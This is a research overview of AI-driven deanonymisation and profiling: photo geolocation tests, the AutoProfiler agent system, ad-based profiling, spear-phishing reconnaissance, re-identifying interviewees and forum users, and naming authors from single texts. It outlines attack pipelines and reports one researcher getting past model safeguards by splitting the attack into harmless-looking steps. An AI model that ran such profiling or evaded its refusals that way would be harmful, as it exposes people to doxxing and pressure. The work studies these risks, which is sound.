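DoxBench may overstate the risk in one respect, because the researchers deliberately composed some scenes with house numbers and licence plates in view. It also leaves out private interiors, so it doesn't measure what a photograph of somebody's kitchen reveals.

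### Locating photographs in 2026

Newer models have not always been better at working out where a photograph was taken. In the summer of 2025 the investigative group Bellingcat tested 24 models on 20 of its staff's holiday photographs. According to GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, Google's AI Mode did best, and GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model it had replaced. Most of the models confidently gave a wrong place at least once. Goedecke's *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* reports a similar decline in a 2026 test on 200 public photographs. o3's median error was 83 km, compared with 163 km for GPT-5.4 and 157 km for GPT-5.5. On DoxBench, however, GPT-5 was slightly more accurate than o3, so the decline does not hold for every kind of picture.

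Some of the best results in 2026 come from tests in which the model can look around. In Mukherjee and colleagues' test of 1,200 Street View locations, Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km and named the right city half the time. Six volunteers, a mix of beginners and intermediate players, had a median error of 996 km and named the right city 7% of the time. Gemini's median error rose to 118 km when it was given only four fixed views from the starting point, and a photograph on a social media account usually offers just one view. Every location in the test was within two miles of a city's official coordinates, so naming the right city almost guaranteed an error of only a few kilometres.

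In *GeoGuesser Bench*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 models with finalists from the GeoGuessr world championship. Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the models, with an average score equivalent to an error of 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged the equivalent of 70 km. But the players had one minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map. Many of the models' failures were refusals to guess. GPT-5.2, for example, scored poorly overall on the locations Mao and colleagues chose themselves, but on those it answered it averaged 4,324 points out of 5,000, more than GPT-5.4.

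For ordinary photographs, *SpotAgent* (2026) reports locating 14% of a standard test set to within 1 km and 40% to within 25 km. It uses a small open model that people can run on their own computers, so a company can't fully prevent this by having its chatbot refuse requests to locate photographs.

### AutoProfiler

An account that has been active for years may contain hundreds of clues, which can be used to correct one another. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, by Yuntao Du and colleagues, presents AutoProfiler, a system that reads such histories. The researchers found that giving a model all of a person's posts at once worked poorly, because most posts reveal nothing and some contradict others. AutoProfiler instead reads the posts in small batches and divides the work among four agents, a scheme the researchers adapted from criminal profiling.

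One agent, the Strategist, chooses each step. It first has the Retriever fetch a batch of posts. Once there are enough posts, the Extractor reads them and proposes facts about the author, each with supporting evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5. It can list up to three possibilities when the answer is uncertain. The Summarizer then compares the new facts with the existing profile, merges duplicates and tries to resolve contradictions. The Strategist can have the Summarizer re-examine doubtful facts or order another batch, and the cycle continues until no posts are left.

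In Ruth Calder's case, the Extractor might use her remark that the ships stop in January to propose three ports on Lake Superior with low confidence. When a later batch contained her complaint about the lift bridge, the Summarizer could drop two of the ports and raise its confidence in Duluth. If she also complained about parking in Chicago, the Summarizer would have to infer that she was visiting. The agents carry forward the facts and the evidence instead of every old post, so they can handle histories of more than 1,500 comments.

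Du and colleagues tested the system on SynthPAI, the dataset of invented Reddit users. The table compares the system with the method from the 2023 Reddit study, in which a model reads everything once.

| Attribute | GPT-4, one reading | GPT-5, one reading | GPT-4 in AutoProfiler | GPT-5 in AutoProfiler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 92.8% | 93.2% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| Place of birth | 88.0% | 89.4% | 92.0% | 94.8% |
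| Location | 80.0% | 84.5% | 88.1% | 89.7% |
| Relationship status | 79.2% | 81.5% | 89.6% | 92.5% |
| Occupation | 73.9% | 78.2% | 95.4% | 97.5% |
| Education | 73.0% | 75.2% | 81.0% | 83.5% |
| Age | 69.4% | 71.9% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Income | 66.7% | 68.4% | 75.6% | 78.9% |

GPT-4 in AutoProfiler beat GPT-5 working alone on all eight attributes. On this test, reorganising the work helped more than switching to a model released more than two years later. The comparison slightly favours AutoProfiler, because the researchers ran it again whenever it answered outside the permitted categories. That could explain part of the large gain on occupation, but probably not the improvement on every attribute.

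The researchers also tested AutoProfiler, running on GPT-4, on the Twitter accounts of 100 real doctoral students. They masked names, places and organisations in the tweets, then checked the facts it inferred against the students' personal web pages and found that 90% were correct. Doctoral students who tweet under their own names may be easier to profile than most people, since they have reasons to write about their work.

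Du and colleagues tested AutoProfiler on 250 very active pseudonymous Reddit users, who had written an average of 857 posts and comments in five months. It produced about 86 facts per person, whereas GPT-4 had correctly inferred fewer than two per person in the 2023 study. AutoProfiler's facts went well beyond the standard eight attributes and included health problems, family troubles and particular fears. It drew some of them from seemingly unrelated remarks. In one example, which the researchers altered to protect the user, it inferred the writer's height from a worry about fitting into a small sports car.

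It is less certain how many of these facts were true. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 and agreed with every fact that had a confidence score of 4 or 5. But they had only the users' posts to check against, so they could confirm only that the facts fitted what the users had written. The confidence scores were also little help in finding errors, because more than 98% of the facts scored 4 or 5. Too few scored lower to show whether low scores were a sign of errors.

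AutoProfiler took about 30 seconds and $0.59 to profile a Twitter user with GPT-4. The researchers did not want to show users' data to outside workers, so they estimated that a person would take an hour and cost $30 to do the same job, making the system 120 times faster and about 50 times cheaper. The Twitter histories were short, at about 2,600 words each, and the Reddit histories were roughly 14 times as long. If the cost rises in proportion to length, each Reddit profile would have cost about $8 at 2024 prices. That is a lot more than the four cents per profile in the 2023 study, but an investigator could still profile hundreds of people on a modest budget.

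### What adverts give away

People also leave traces they didn't write, such as the adverts they are shown. Since 2022 Meta has not let advertisers select Facebook users by political belief, religion, sexual orientation or interest in health causes. But its software still tracks who responds to which adverts, so the adverts a person sees still reflect private traits.

Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, tested how much a model could learn about people from the adverts they see, using more than 435,000 advert displays that 891 Australian volunteers had recorded with a browser plug-in. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advert, drew conclusions from each browsing session and then combined the sessions into a profile. It inferred party preference, employment and education more accurately than guesses from census figures, and about as accurately as human judges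 or better. It was also 223 times cheaper than the judges and 52 times faster. Even a single browsing session could be enough for a useful profile.

This method is harder to use against a chosen target such as Ruth Calder, because her adverts appear only on her own screen. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could see them through a seemingly harmless browser extension. The method would suit someone who wanted to profile whoever installed the extension, but it isn't open-source intelligence.

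### Profiles of named people

AutoProfiler and the advert study infer traits without looking for the person's name. In late 2024, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues tested an agent that starts with a name and searches the web for information about that person (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*). Phishing uses deceptive messages to get people to do something harmful, such as clicking a malicious link, and spear phishing tailors the message to the recipient.

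The researchers recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, in return for a $5 gift card or donation. The participants gave their affiliation and main field of work and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. They learned only afterwards that the emails were simulated phishing and that the researchers had recorded whether they clicked. The researchers assigned them at random to four groups of about 25.

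For the 51 people in two of the groups, an agent running on GPT-4o searched the web and wrote a profile of each person's interests, projects and colleagues. It usually stopped after two to five sources, such as a personal website or a staff page. The profile was accurate and useful for 45 people (88%). For four (8%), the agent found the right person but little information, and for two (4%) it profiled somebody else. The model never refused to do this research, although most models refused when the researchers explicitly asked for a phishing email.

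Claude 3.5 Sonnet then used the profiles to write the emails. In one group it worked alone, and in the other a person could correct the profile or the text before the email went out.

| Email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| AI profile and email, no human help | 54% |
| AI profile and email, with human corrections | 56% |

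The agent made reconnaissance cheaper. The researchers took about 23 minutes to compile each of four profiles by hand and another 10 minutes to write each email, while the automated process cost about four cents per email. But the high success rate for finding the right person depended on advantages that a real attacker might not have. The participants had supplied their affiliation and field, which helped distinguish them from others with the same name. They were also mostly students and academics, who often put their work online so that people can find it.

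The click rates don't show how much the profiles helped. The human experts used no individual profiles and sent everyone in their group the same invitation to join a research project, changing little besides the name. It did as well as the tailored emails. Heiding and colleagues expect that a shared email would fail with a more varied audience, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Measuring the profiles' effect would have required another group whose emails Claude wrote without profiles. The groups were also so small that one extra click moved a rate by about four percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a real difference between the experts' email and the AI's.

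Some indirect evidence suggests that the profiles mattered. Among recipients who answered a follow-up question, about 40% in the two AI groups said the personal content had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the experts' group. Later research has not settled whether the profiles made a difference. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people how suspicious such emails seemed but, for ethical reasons, did not measure how well they worked on their intended targets.

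The experiment demonstrates only part of the reconnaissance needed for a campaign to pressure somebody. The agent usually found the right person and something that interested them, but the researchers already had a way to reach the participants. The agent's profiles described research interests, not debts, illnesses or family quarrels. The 54% click rate is also very weak evidence of how often a threat would succeed, because clicking on an attractive offer requires almost nothing of the recipient, whereas an official who resigns or a witness who stays silent gives up something important.

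### The steps that people still did by hand

Du and colleagues didn't give AutoProfiler a component for naming an account's owner, partly for ethical reasons. To test whether its profiles were enough to identify people, they took the ten Reddit users with the most identifying details and searched a professional networking site by hand. The inferred facts narrowed each user down to between one and five members of the site, compared with between 32 and 89 using facts from earlier language-model methods. One user matched a single member on location, occupation, education and gender, and the age and language also fitted. The researchers don't report confirming any of the matches, and a user with no profile on the site could still resemble a member.

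These ten were the easiest cases. In another test, the researchers picked users at random and grouped them by how much they had written. The search left about 10 candidates for users with more than 800 comments and 88 for those with fewer than 300. Users who revealed the most sensitive facts tended to reveal the fewest identifying ones, so the accounts most useful for putting pressure on someone were often the hardest to connect to a name.

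None of these systems could assemble a full dossier without help. AutoProfiler read one account on one site, and the photograph tests covered only finding a location, not identifying who lived there. Heiding and colleagues' agent searched for a person across several sites, but it started with the right affiliation and stopped once it had enough for an email. An investigator combining these results had to check at each step that they concerned the same person. In 2025, someone trying to get from tidewater's posts to Ruth Calder's address would still have had to find the photograph from the county fair and recognise the quilt.

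## Putting names to pseudonymous accounts, early 2026

In the 2025 experiments, a person still had to connect an account to a name. Around the turn of the year, researchers showed that agents could do this too. One of the earliest demonstrations used interviews instead of forum posts.

On December 4, 2025, Anthropic introduced Anthropic Interviewer, an AI tool that interviews people by chat, and published 1,250 transcripts of people describing how they use AI at work. The interviewees were 1,000 people from the general workforce, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs. Anthropic had redacted some identifying details. Within a day, Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, wrote to the company with examples of interviewees whom widely available models could identify.

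### Six of 24 scientists

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used only the scientists' transcripts. The interviewer had asked each scientist to describe a recent research project, from the first idea to the finished work. Many answers therefore give details of work the scientist may have published under their own name. Redacting a university's name does little to hide the scientist's identity if the answer still explains an unusual problem and how the team solved it.

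Li first had a model pick out the transcripts that discussed at least one published work, which left 24 of the 125. An agent then searched the web for publications that fitted each description. It gave reasons for and against each match and rated its confidence on a five-step scale from "very low" to "very high". Li repeated the search until no new candidates got the top rating, then compared the top-rated publications with the transcripts by hand.

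Seven transcripts had a match rated "very high", and Li accepted six of these matches, covering a quarter of the 24 transcripts. In the seventh case, the scientist's main project was probably still under review, and the agent had found other papers that resembled it. Finding the right paper doesn't always identify the speaker, because a paper with five authors only narrows the search to five people, though some of the six works were theses, which have one author. Li also had no list of the real interviewees to check the answers against.

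Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents. Typing requests into an ordinary chatbot with web search worked about as well. Li got past the models' safeguards by dividing the attack into steps that each looked harmless.

Someone planning to pressure a scientist would get more than a name from the transcripts. Some interviewees doubted their own technical skills, criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break the rules of a journal or employer. An attacker usually has to find the person and the sensitive fact separately, but here one document provides both, with the sensitive fact in the target's own words.

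Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the public release of their raw transcripts and had been advised to leave out identifying information if they wanted anonymity. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". By January 8, 2026, it had clarified the consent terms in the dataset's description and taken no further action.

In a February 2026 study, Lermen and colleagues tried the same transcripts without dividing the task into harmless-looking steps. They selected 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their agent named 11 and gave no name for the other 22. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found contradictions in two of the 11 cases and counted the other nine as correct. Li's attack identified about 5% of all 125 scientists and this one about 7%, though nobody could fully verify either result.

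In October, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the attack to all 1,250 interviews. The agent gave confident answers for 124 of them on the first pass, but in 60 of those cases it had only found Anthropic's dataset online. Wen and Li repeated the search up to four times and kept only people whom the agent named at least three times. That left 43 matches (3.4% of the interviews), only three of them from the creative group. Repeating the search filters out names the agent reached by chance, but a remaining match can still be wrong if the agent makes the same mistake every time.

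### Hacker News users

To measure how often an agent is right, researchers need accounts whose owners they already know. Lermen and colleagues point out that unmasking people who want to stay anonymous would be wrong, and that researchers would have no way to check the answers. So they used the accounts of people who had identified themselves and removed the identifying details.

The researchers found 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, whose public descriptions linked to their LinkedIn pages. A model summarised each user's comments and submissions into a profile of their career, interests and circumstances. The researchers then had the profiles stripped of anything that would lead straight to the user in a web search, such as names, usernames, personal websites and the titles of software projects. The profiles kept details such as a favourite café or a colleague,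 because searching for those would lead to the café or the colleague instead.

An agent received each edited profile and searched the web for its owner. It named the right person for 226 of the 338 users, or 67%, and the wrong person for 25. Two smaller tests used Reddit accounts that the researchers edited in the same way. These belonged to academics whose usernames contained their real names, and to software engineers who had posted their LinkedIn pages to get résumé advice.

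| People | Tested | Right | Wrong | No name given | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 86 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 7 | 52% | 72% |
| Software engineers on Reddit | 36 | 9 | 1 | 26 | 25% | 90% |
| Interviewed scientists | 33 | 9 | 2 | 22 | 27% | 82% |

The published counts for Hacker News leave one user unaccounted for, and the scientists' row relies on the researchers' own judgment of the matches. The software engineers were probably hard to find because, with their names and links removed, many had left only general remarks about programming and seldom mentioned an employer or project that would set them apart.

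Each attempt cost between one and four dollars. Because the agent succeeded with two Hacker News users in three, a correct name cost about $1.50 to $6. A list of inferred attributes cost four cents in 2023, but it did not include a name. Lermen and colleagues say that the same work could take a human investigator hours, although they did not time anyone doing it. The agent's task ended with a name, but Paleka, Lermen and colleagues tested agents on writing whole dossiers in December (*AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, 2026).

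### The four-stage method

An agent on the open web is difficult to study. Researchers can't see how a commercial search engine chooses its results, so they can't tell how much of the agent's success is due to the model. The test also gives only one pair of figures for recall and precision, so they can't tell what recall would be if the agent were more cautious. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system that searches a fixed candidate pool in four stages, which they call extract, search, reason and calibrate.

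In their largest test with it, the researchers started from names. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and tried to find each person's account among about 89,000 active Hacker News users. They had first removed names and links from the accounts. Someone who knew an official's name and wanted to read what the official had written under a pseudonym would face the same task.

In the extract stage, a model reads an account's comments and summarises what they reveal about the author in a form that a computer can compare. A person once had to do this reading before a method like the Netflix attack could work on forum posts.

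In the search stage, a program converts every summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers even if they share few words, so "drives an ambulance in Leeds" ends up close to "Yorkshire paramedic". The program treats each list as a direction in space and measures the angle between two of them, which is small when the summaries are alike. This comparison is quick enough to run against all 89,000 accounts, and the program returns the 100 closest.

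Embeddings work well for finding people who resemble each other, but they often miss a detail that rules somebody out. A summary that mentions moving to Berlin in 2014 is very close in meaning to one that mentions moving there in 2019, although they probably describe different people. To catch such cases, the reason stage has models read the candidates closely, which would be too expensive for 89,000 accounts but is affordable for 100. A cheaper model picks the most likely candidate or rejects them all. If it picks one, a stronger model, GPT-5.2, examines the pair.

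In the final stage, calibrate, GPT-5.2 gives each match a confidence score, and the attacker reports only matches that score above a threshold. By moving the threshold, the researchers could measure recall at any level of precision.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | At 98% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 16.1% | 4.4% |
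| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 44.8% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

For the first row, the researchers described each person with 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as a programming language, a city or an employer, and gave rare attributes more weight. This version of the Netflix attack ranked the right account first for 5% of people. But its scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, so at 90% precision its recall was only 0.1%, or one person out of 987.

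At 99% precision, search alone found about 43 people and the full method about 445. Part of this tenfold gain came from choosing better candidates, and part from better confidence scores, which help the attacker decide which choices to trust. At 90% precision, where the attacker can tolerate more errors and confidence scores matter less, reasoning only doubled recall, from 26% to 54%. Much of the gain at 99% therefore probably came from better confidence scores. High reasoning effort, which lets GPT-5.2 work through a comparison for longer, also helped mainly at the strictest settings.

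The 45.1% figure is less exact than it looks. At 99% precision, 445 correct names allow only four wrong ones, so one or two more confident mistakes could force the attacker to raise the threshold and lose many correct matches. In a separate analysis of pool size, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% recall for the same pool at the same precision and do not explain the difference. Even the lower figure is hundreds of times the older method's result.

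### Larger pools

The target is harder to pick out in a bigger candidate pool because more people in it resemble them. To measure this effect, the researchers repeated the LinkedIn test with smaller selections of the Hacker News accounts that always included the correct one. At 90% precision, the full method had a recall of 68% with 1,000 candidates, 63% with 10,000 and 55% with 89,000. The recall of search alone fell from 48% to 27% over the same range.

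These results lie close to a straight line if each step along the horizontal axis is a tenfold increase in the pool. For a pool of *N* accounts, the line for the full method is

Recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ *N*

so every tenfold increase costs about nine percentage points. Extending the line to one million accounts gives a recall of about 45%, and extending it to 100 million gives 27%. Both are extrapolations, because the largest pool in the test had 89,000 accounts. The projection to 100 million goes more than a thousand times beyond that, on the assumption that nothing about the task changes along the way. One reason for doubt is that Hacker News users write a great deal about their jobs, and LinkedIn profiles consist mostly of jobs. In a pool drawn from the general population, much of what people write might have no counterpart in the profile that an attacker starts from.

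### Two halves of a Reddit account

Accounts that link to a real name are scarce, so the researchers also made test cases by splitting Reddit accounts in two. Given the first half of an account, the system had to find the second half among those of thousands of other accounts. This is like linking somebody's main account to a secret one, or an abandoned account to its replacement.

The first Reddit experiment used film discussions by 9,781 people who in 2024 had posted both in Reddit's largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, such as a forum for horror films. A model converted their comments into lists of films, dates and ratings. It estimated the ratings because few people on Reddit give films a numerical score. The system then had to match each person's posts in the large forum to their posts in the small ones. On average, the two sets of posts had only two or three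 films in common, and for nearly half the people they had just one.

Recall was 8.5% at 90% precision and 2.8% at 99%, where the Netflix method found nobody. The original Netflix attack did far better in simulations, where its clues came from the same record it was trying to find. On Reddit, the two halves overlapped much less and the ratings were guesses.

Results improved sharply for people who had discussed many of the same films in both places.

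| Films in common | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

Longer comments may explain part of the increase. People whose two accounts had ten films in common had probably also written more about each film, and the model that checked a match could read their comments in full. In an invented example from Lermen and colleagues, two accounts both praise the same actor, a rooftop fight and its neon lighting. Thousands of people might have liked the film, but very few would mention all three details. Whatever the cause, the risk grows with how much a person posts about the same interests under two names. The group that was easiest to match had only 241 people, about 2% of the sample.

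For the second experiment, the researchers split the comments from each of 5,000 accounts into an earlier and a later half. They discarded a year of comments in the middle, so that the two halves would not cover the same news or the same house move, and required at least 100 comments in each half. They added the later halves of 5,000 other accounts to the pool as distractors. A model reduced each half to a list of lasting traits, such as a profession, a town, a chronic illness or an unusual pet.

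This experiment shows most clearly what each stage contributes. At 99% precision, the Netflix method, which here compared the forums that people posted in, had a recall of 0.2%. Extraction and search reached 16.0%. Search ranked the right account first about 60% of the time and in the top 15 about 80% of the time, so a model then chose among those 15. This raised recall to 20.3%, and a new calibration method raised it to 38.4%. At 90% precision, the full method had a recall of 67.3%.

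The new calibration method used a tournament to rank proposed matches. In each round, a model compared two matches at a time and picked the more plausible one. Each match was then rated on its wins and losses, as chess players are, and compared with a similarly rated match in the next round. Fifteen rounds produced a ranking of all the matches from most to least plausible, so the attacker could accept those at the top. Comparing two matches may be easier for a model than scoring each one on a consistent scale.

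A tournament needs thousands of matches to compare, so it is useless for identifying one particular person. It suits an attacker who collects accounts in bulk and will take whichever names turn out to be reliable. It also doesn't always improve results. In the film experiment, it lowered recall at 99% precision from about 3% to 0.7%, perhaps because the model judging the comparisons was much weaker than the one that produced the original confidence scores.

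### When the owner isn't in the pool

All the recall figures for the four-stage method so far come from tests in which every account had a match in the pool. In a real case, the owner may have no LinkedIn page, or may never have used a second forum. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how precision changes as such accounts become more common:

Precision(π) = π·TPR / (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

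In this formula, π is the share of investigated accounts whose owner is in the pool. TPR, the true positive rate, is the same as recall. FMR, the false match rate, is the share of accounts with an owner in the pool that the method matches to the wrong person. FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of accounts with no owner in the pool that the method matches to anyone.

Suppose a method has a TPR of 0.45, an FMR of 0.02 and an FPIR of 0.01. These rates are invented, but a method with them would be careful, naming someone for only one in a hundred of the accounts whose owners are not in the pool. If every owner is in the pool, π is 1, the last term is zero, and precision is 0.45 / 0.47, or about 96%.

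Now suppose the investigator has 10,000 accounts and only 100 of the owners are in the pool, so that π is 0.01. The method works as well as before, naming 45 of the 100 correctly and two wrongly. It also names someone for 1% of the other 9,900 accounts, which adds 99 wrong names. Only 45 of the 146 names are right, a precision of 31%.

A stricter threshold can restore precision. Suppose the investigator raises it until the method correctly names only 20 of the 100 findable people, almost never mistakes them for others, and names someone for just two of the remaining 9,900 accounts. Precision returns to about 90%, but recall falls from 45% to 20%. Someone who needs to identify a particular critic or witness then has a one-in-five chance, and only if that person is in the pool.

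The investigator also has to know which confidence threshold to use, and that depends on the model. In a test by Wen and Li on invented interviews with known answers, about 44% of the names that Gemini 3.1 Pro rated "high" were right, compared with 97% of those it rated "very high". For several other models, the two ratings were almost equally reliable. An investigator who took "high" at face value could be badly misled, and would need a set of accounts with known owners to check how often that rating is right.

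Lermen and colleagues tested the limits of a stricter threshold by adding 5,000 halves of Reddit accounts that had no match in the pool. They report that, without the tournament, their method kept a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. They warn that estimates for such rare matches are unstable. To reach 90% precision under those conditions, the method can wrongly name someone for no more than about one in a million unmatched accounts, and a single wrong name among the 5,000 would already be a rate of 200 in a million.

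The reported 9% therefore comes from a threshold at which the method gave no name for any of the 5,000 accounts. That is a good result, but a method that makes no mistakes in 5,000 attempts could still have a true error rate of about 600 in a million. At that rate, if one account in 10,000 had a findable owner, only 1 to 2% of the names the method gave would be correct. The experiment supports the claim that a strict threshold can reliably find some people when matches are fairly uncommon, but it used too few accounts to show that this still works when matches are extremely rare.

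Lermen and colleagues also project a recall of about 35% at 90% precision for the date-split accounts in a pool of one million. They extrapolated from results for only three pool sizes, the largest of them 10,000, and advise reading the figure with large margins of error.

### Were these people easy to find?

The most serious objection is that the tests included Hacker News users who linked to their LinkedIn pages and so weren't hiding who they were. Such users may mention an employer or a conference without a second thought, and removing their names afterwards doesn't make their posts any more guarded. Someone with a reason to hide would leave out or change many of these details. A reader made this point in the comments on Lermen and colleagues' summary of the study, and CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* gives it as an important caveat.

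Lermen and colleagues concede that their edited Hacker News profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts, and that their tests may overestimate recall. But they argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other people. A well-calibrated method should decline to answer when it finds little evidence about a careful user, so any name it does give would still probably be right.

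The last step of this argument doesn't follow, because precision depends on the number of right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose, using the same invented rates and with every owner in the pool, that recall falls from 45% to 5% because careful people are harder to find. If the method still names the wrong person 2% of the time, precision drops from 96% to 71%. To keep precision high, the rate of wrong guesses would have to fall along with recall, and an attacker would need a way to check that it had.

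The rate of wrong guesses also varied between groups in the agent's own tests. It named the wrong person for 7% of the Hacker News users, 3% of the software engineers and 20% of the academics. The engineers and academics, both Reddit groups, are so few that chance could explain much of the difference. Still, the result for academics is a reason for caution, because an agent can confuse people who study the same subject at similar institutions. The result for software engineers fits the authors' reply better, since the agent identified few of them and mostly abstained on the rest.

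Splitting accounts avoids part of the problem, because the researchers did not choose those Reddit users for having revealed their names. But the person who wrote both halves of an account had no reason to behave differently in each, whereas someone with a secret account may deliberately keep their town, job and hobbies out of it. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation too. They argue that success in several tests with different weaknesses is better evidence than success in any one, which is reasonable for linking ordinary accounts.

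The redacted interviews are probably the closest to a real case, as another commenter suggested, because Anthropic had already tried to remove identifying details and the researchers had no links to start from. The agent identified about 7% of the scientists, and Wen and Li found matches for 3.4% of all interviewees, both much lower than 67%. These figures are not estimates for pseudonymous forum users, since an interview is short and a forum account may contain years of comments. Scientists also leave an unusually searchable record. In Wen and Li's invented interviews, which they based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, models confidently and correctly identified 51% of professors on average but only 6% of actors.

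The models may also have recognised some people from memory rather than by reasoning, since Hacker News and Reddit are probably in their training data. Lermen and colleagues answer that more reasoning improved the results, which memory alone would not explain, and that LinkedIn profiles are probably not in the training data. Later work suggests that memory can still contribute. Three open-weight models in Wen and Li's test named 15 to 28% of the interviewees without web search, and Iyyer (2026) reports in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that newer models can name some authors from their writing alone. This makes it less clear why the attacks work, but people are no safer if a model identifies them from memory.

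The tests show that a cheap automated search can name many people who write freely about their work and have a public professional record. Anyone who relied on being too much trouble to investigate now has little protection. Daniel Paleka, a co-author of the study, told CyberScoop that this security model "is now broken". No one has yet measured how well the methods work against people who take care to hide.

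Ruth Calder takes no such care, but she would still be hard to identify. She has published nothing and may have no LinkedIn page, so even an agent that worked out that tidewater dispatches school buses in Duluth might find no list of dispatchers to search. The best clue to her name is the photograph from the county fair, but these systems compared only text.

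## Naming the author of a single text, 2026

A model can sometimes name the author of an unsigned text without searching the web, as the agents in the early 2026 studies did, or comparing one account with thousands of others, as the four-stage method did. It is given only the text, with no list of candidates or other samples of the person's writing, and answers from what it learned in training. The text can be new, but the model must have encountered the writer during training. The 2012 style analysis instead needed samples from every blogger it might name.

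### Unpublished drafts

Writers began reporting in April 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, that a model could name the author of a single text. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, by the journalist Kelsey Piper, describes a test using 125 words of her unpublished column about a foreign television series. Opus 4.7 named Piper, while ChatGPT and Gemini each guessed a different well-known writer. Opus 4.7 also identified her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. A friend repeated the tests on another computer, in case Piper's account had given the answer away, and got the same result.

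Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes the journalist Megan McArdle, whom Opus 4.7 named from 1,441 words of one unpublished novel, 1,132 words of another and as few as 124 words of a eulogy. In *Automated Deanonymization is Here*, the blogger jefftk (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, ChatGPT and Gemini each identified who wrote three unpublished passages, but none identified who wrote any of four college application drafts from 2003. *Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the model correctly named Stevens from a new description of a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move, even though Stevens is a minor blogger who had written almost nothing about the sport. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that a model identified Semafor writer Tom Chivers from a passage in his book, but the book came out in 2019, so the model may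 have known the passage itself.

These are anecdotes, mostly from people with a great deal of public writing, and successes make better articles than failures. In *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, Mills, who had blogged publicly for more than ten years, reports that Claude could not name the author of a recent post even though the pasted text included the blog's title. Mills suspects that the model picks the most famous writer in a niche, who will sometimes be the right one. Piper's tests on friends give this some support. Opus 4.7 didn't name friends who had published little, but it did name other people in their circle, including Piper.

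### 18,677 texts

A fairer test needs many texts by many people, including obscure ones. Iyyer and eleven colleagues published such a test in November 2026. They gave five models one text at a time and asked for the author's name or username, the clues behind the answer and a confidence level. They avoided chat apps because, in an early run, a coding tool had named its user as the author and quoted the user's email address.

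The researchers chose texts that the models could not have memorised with their authors' names attached. The largest set is 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The conference never revealed which of the 3,342 reviewers wrote which review. One of the study's authors, who had helped run the conference, worked on these reviews alone so that nobody else would see them. Six researchers contributed another 398 of their own anonymous reviews. The remaining texts are public but appeared after September 22, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, but its training data ends in June.

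The table shows how often each model named the right author, as a share of the texts it answered.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Other private reviews | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| Language-technology papers | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% | 7.6% |
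| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% | 2.4% |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| Public journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% | 5.7% |

The ICML figures allow for abbreviated first names and missing middle names. When the name had to match exactly, Fable 5.2 scored 50.2%. For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct. The scores for journal reviews would be higher without the 770 that a detector marked as AI-generated. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of those and 39.3% of the rest. The study also found that the newest models tell AI-written text from human text about as well as dedicated detectors do.

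An author angry about a rejected paper could identify its reviewers with better than 55% accuracy, because ICML publishes a list of its reviewers. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names, its accuracy on 2,000 of the reviews rose to 76%. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, which limited the highest possible score to 84%, so the model was right about 90% of the time for reviews by people on the list.

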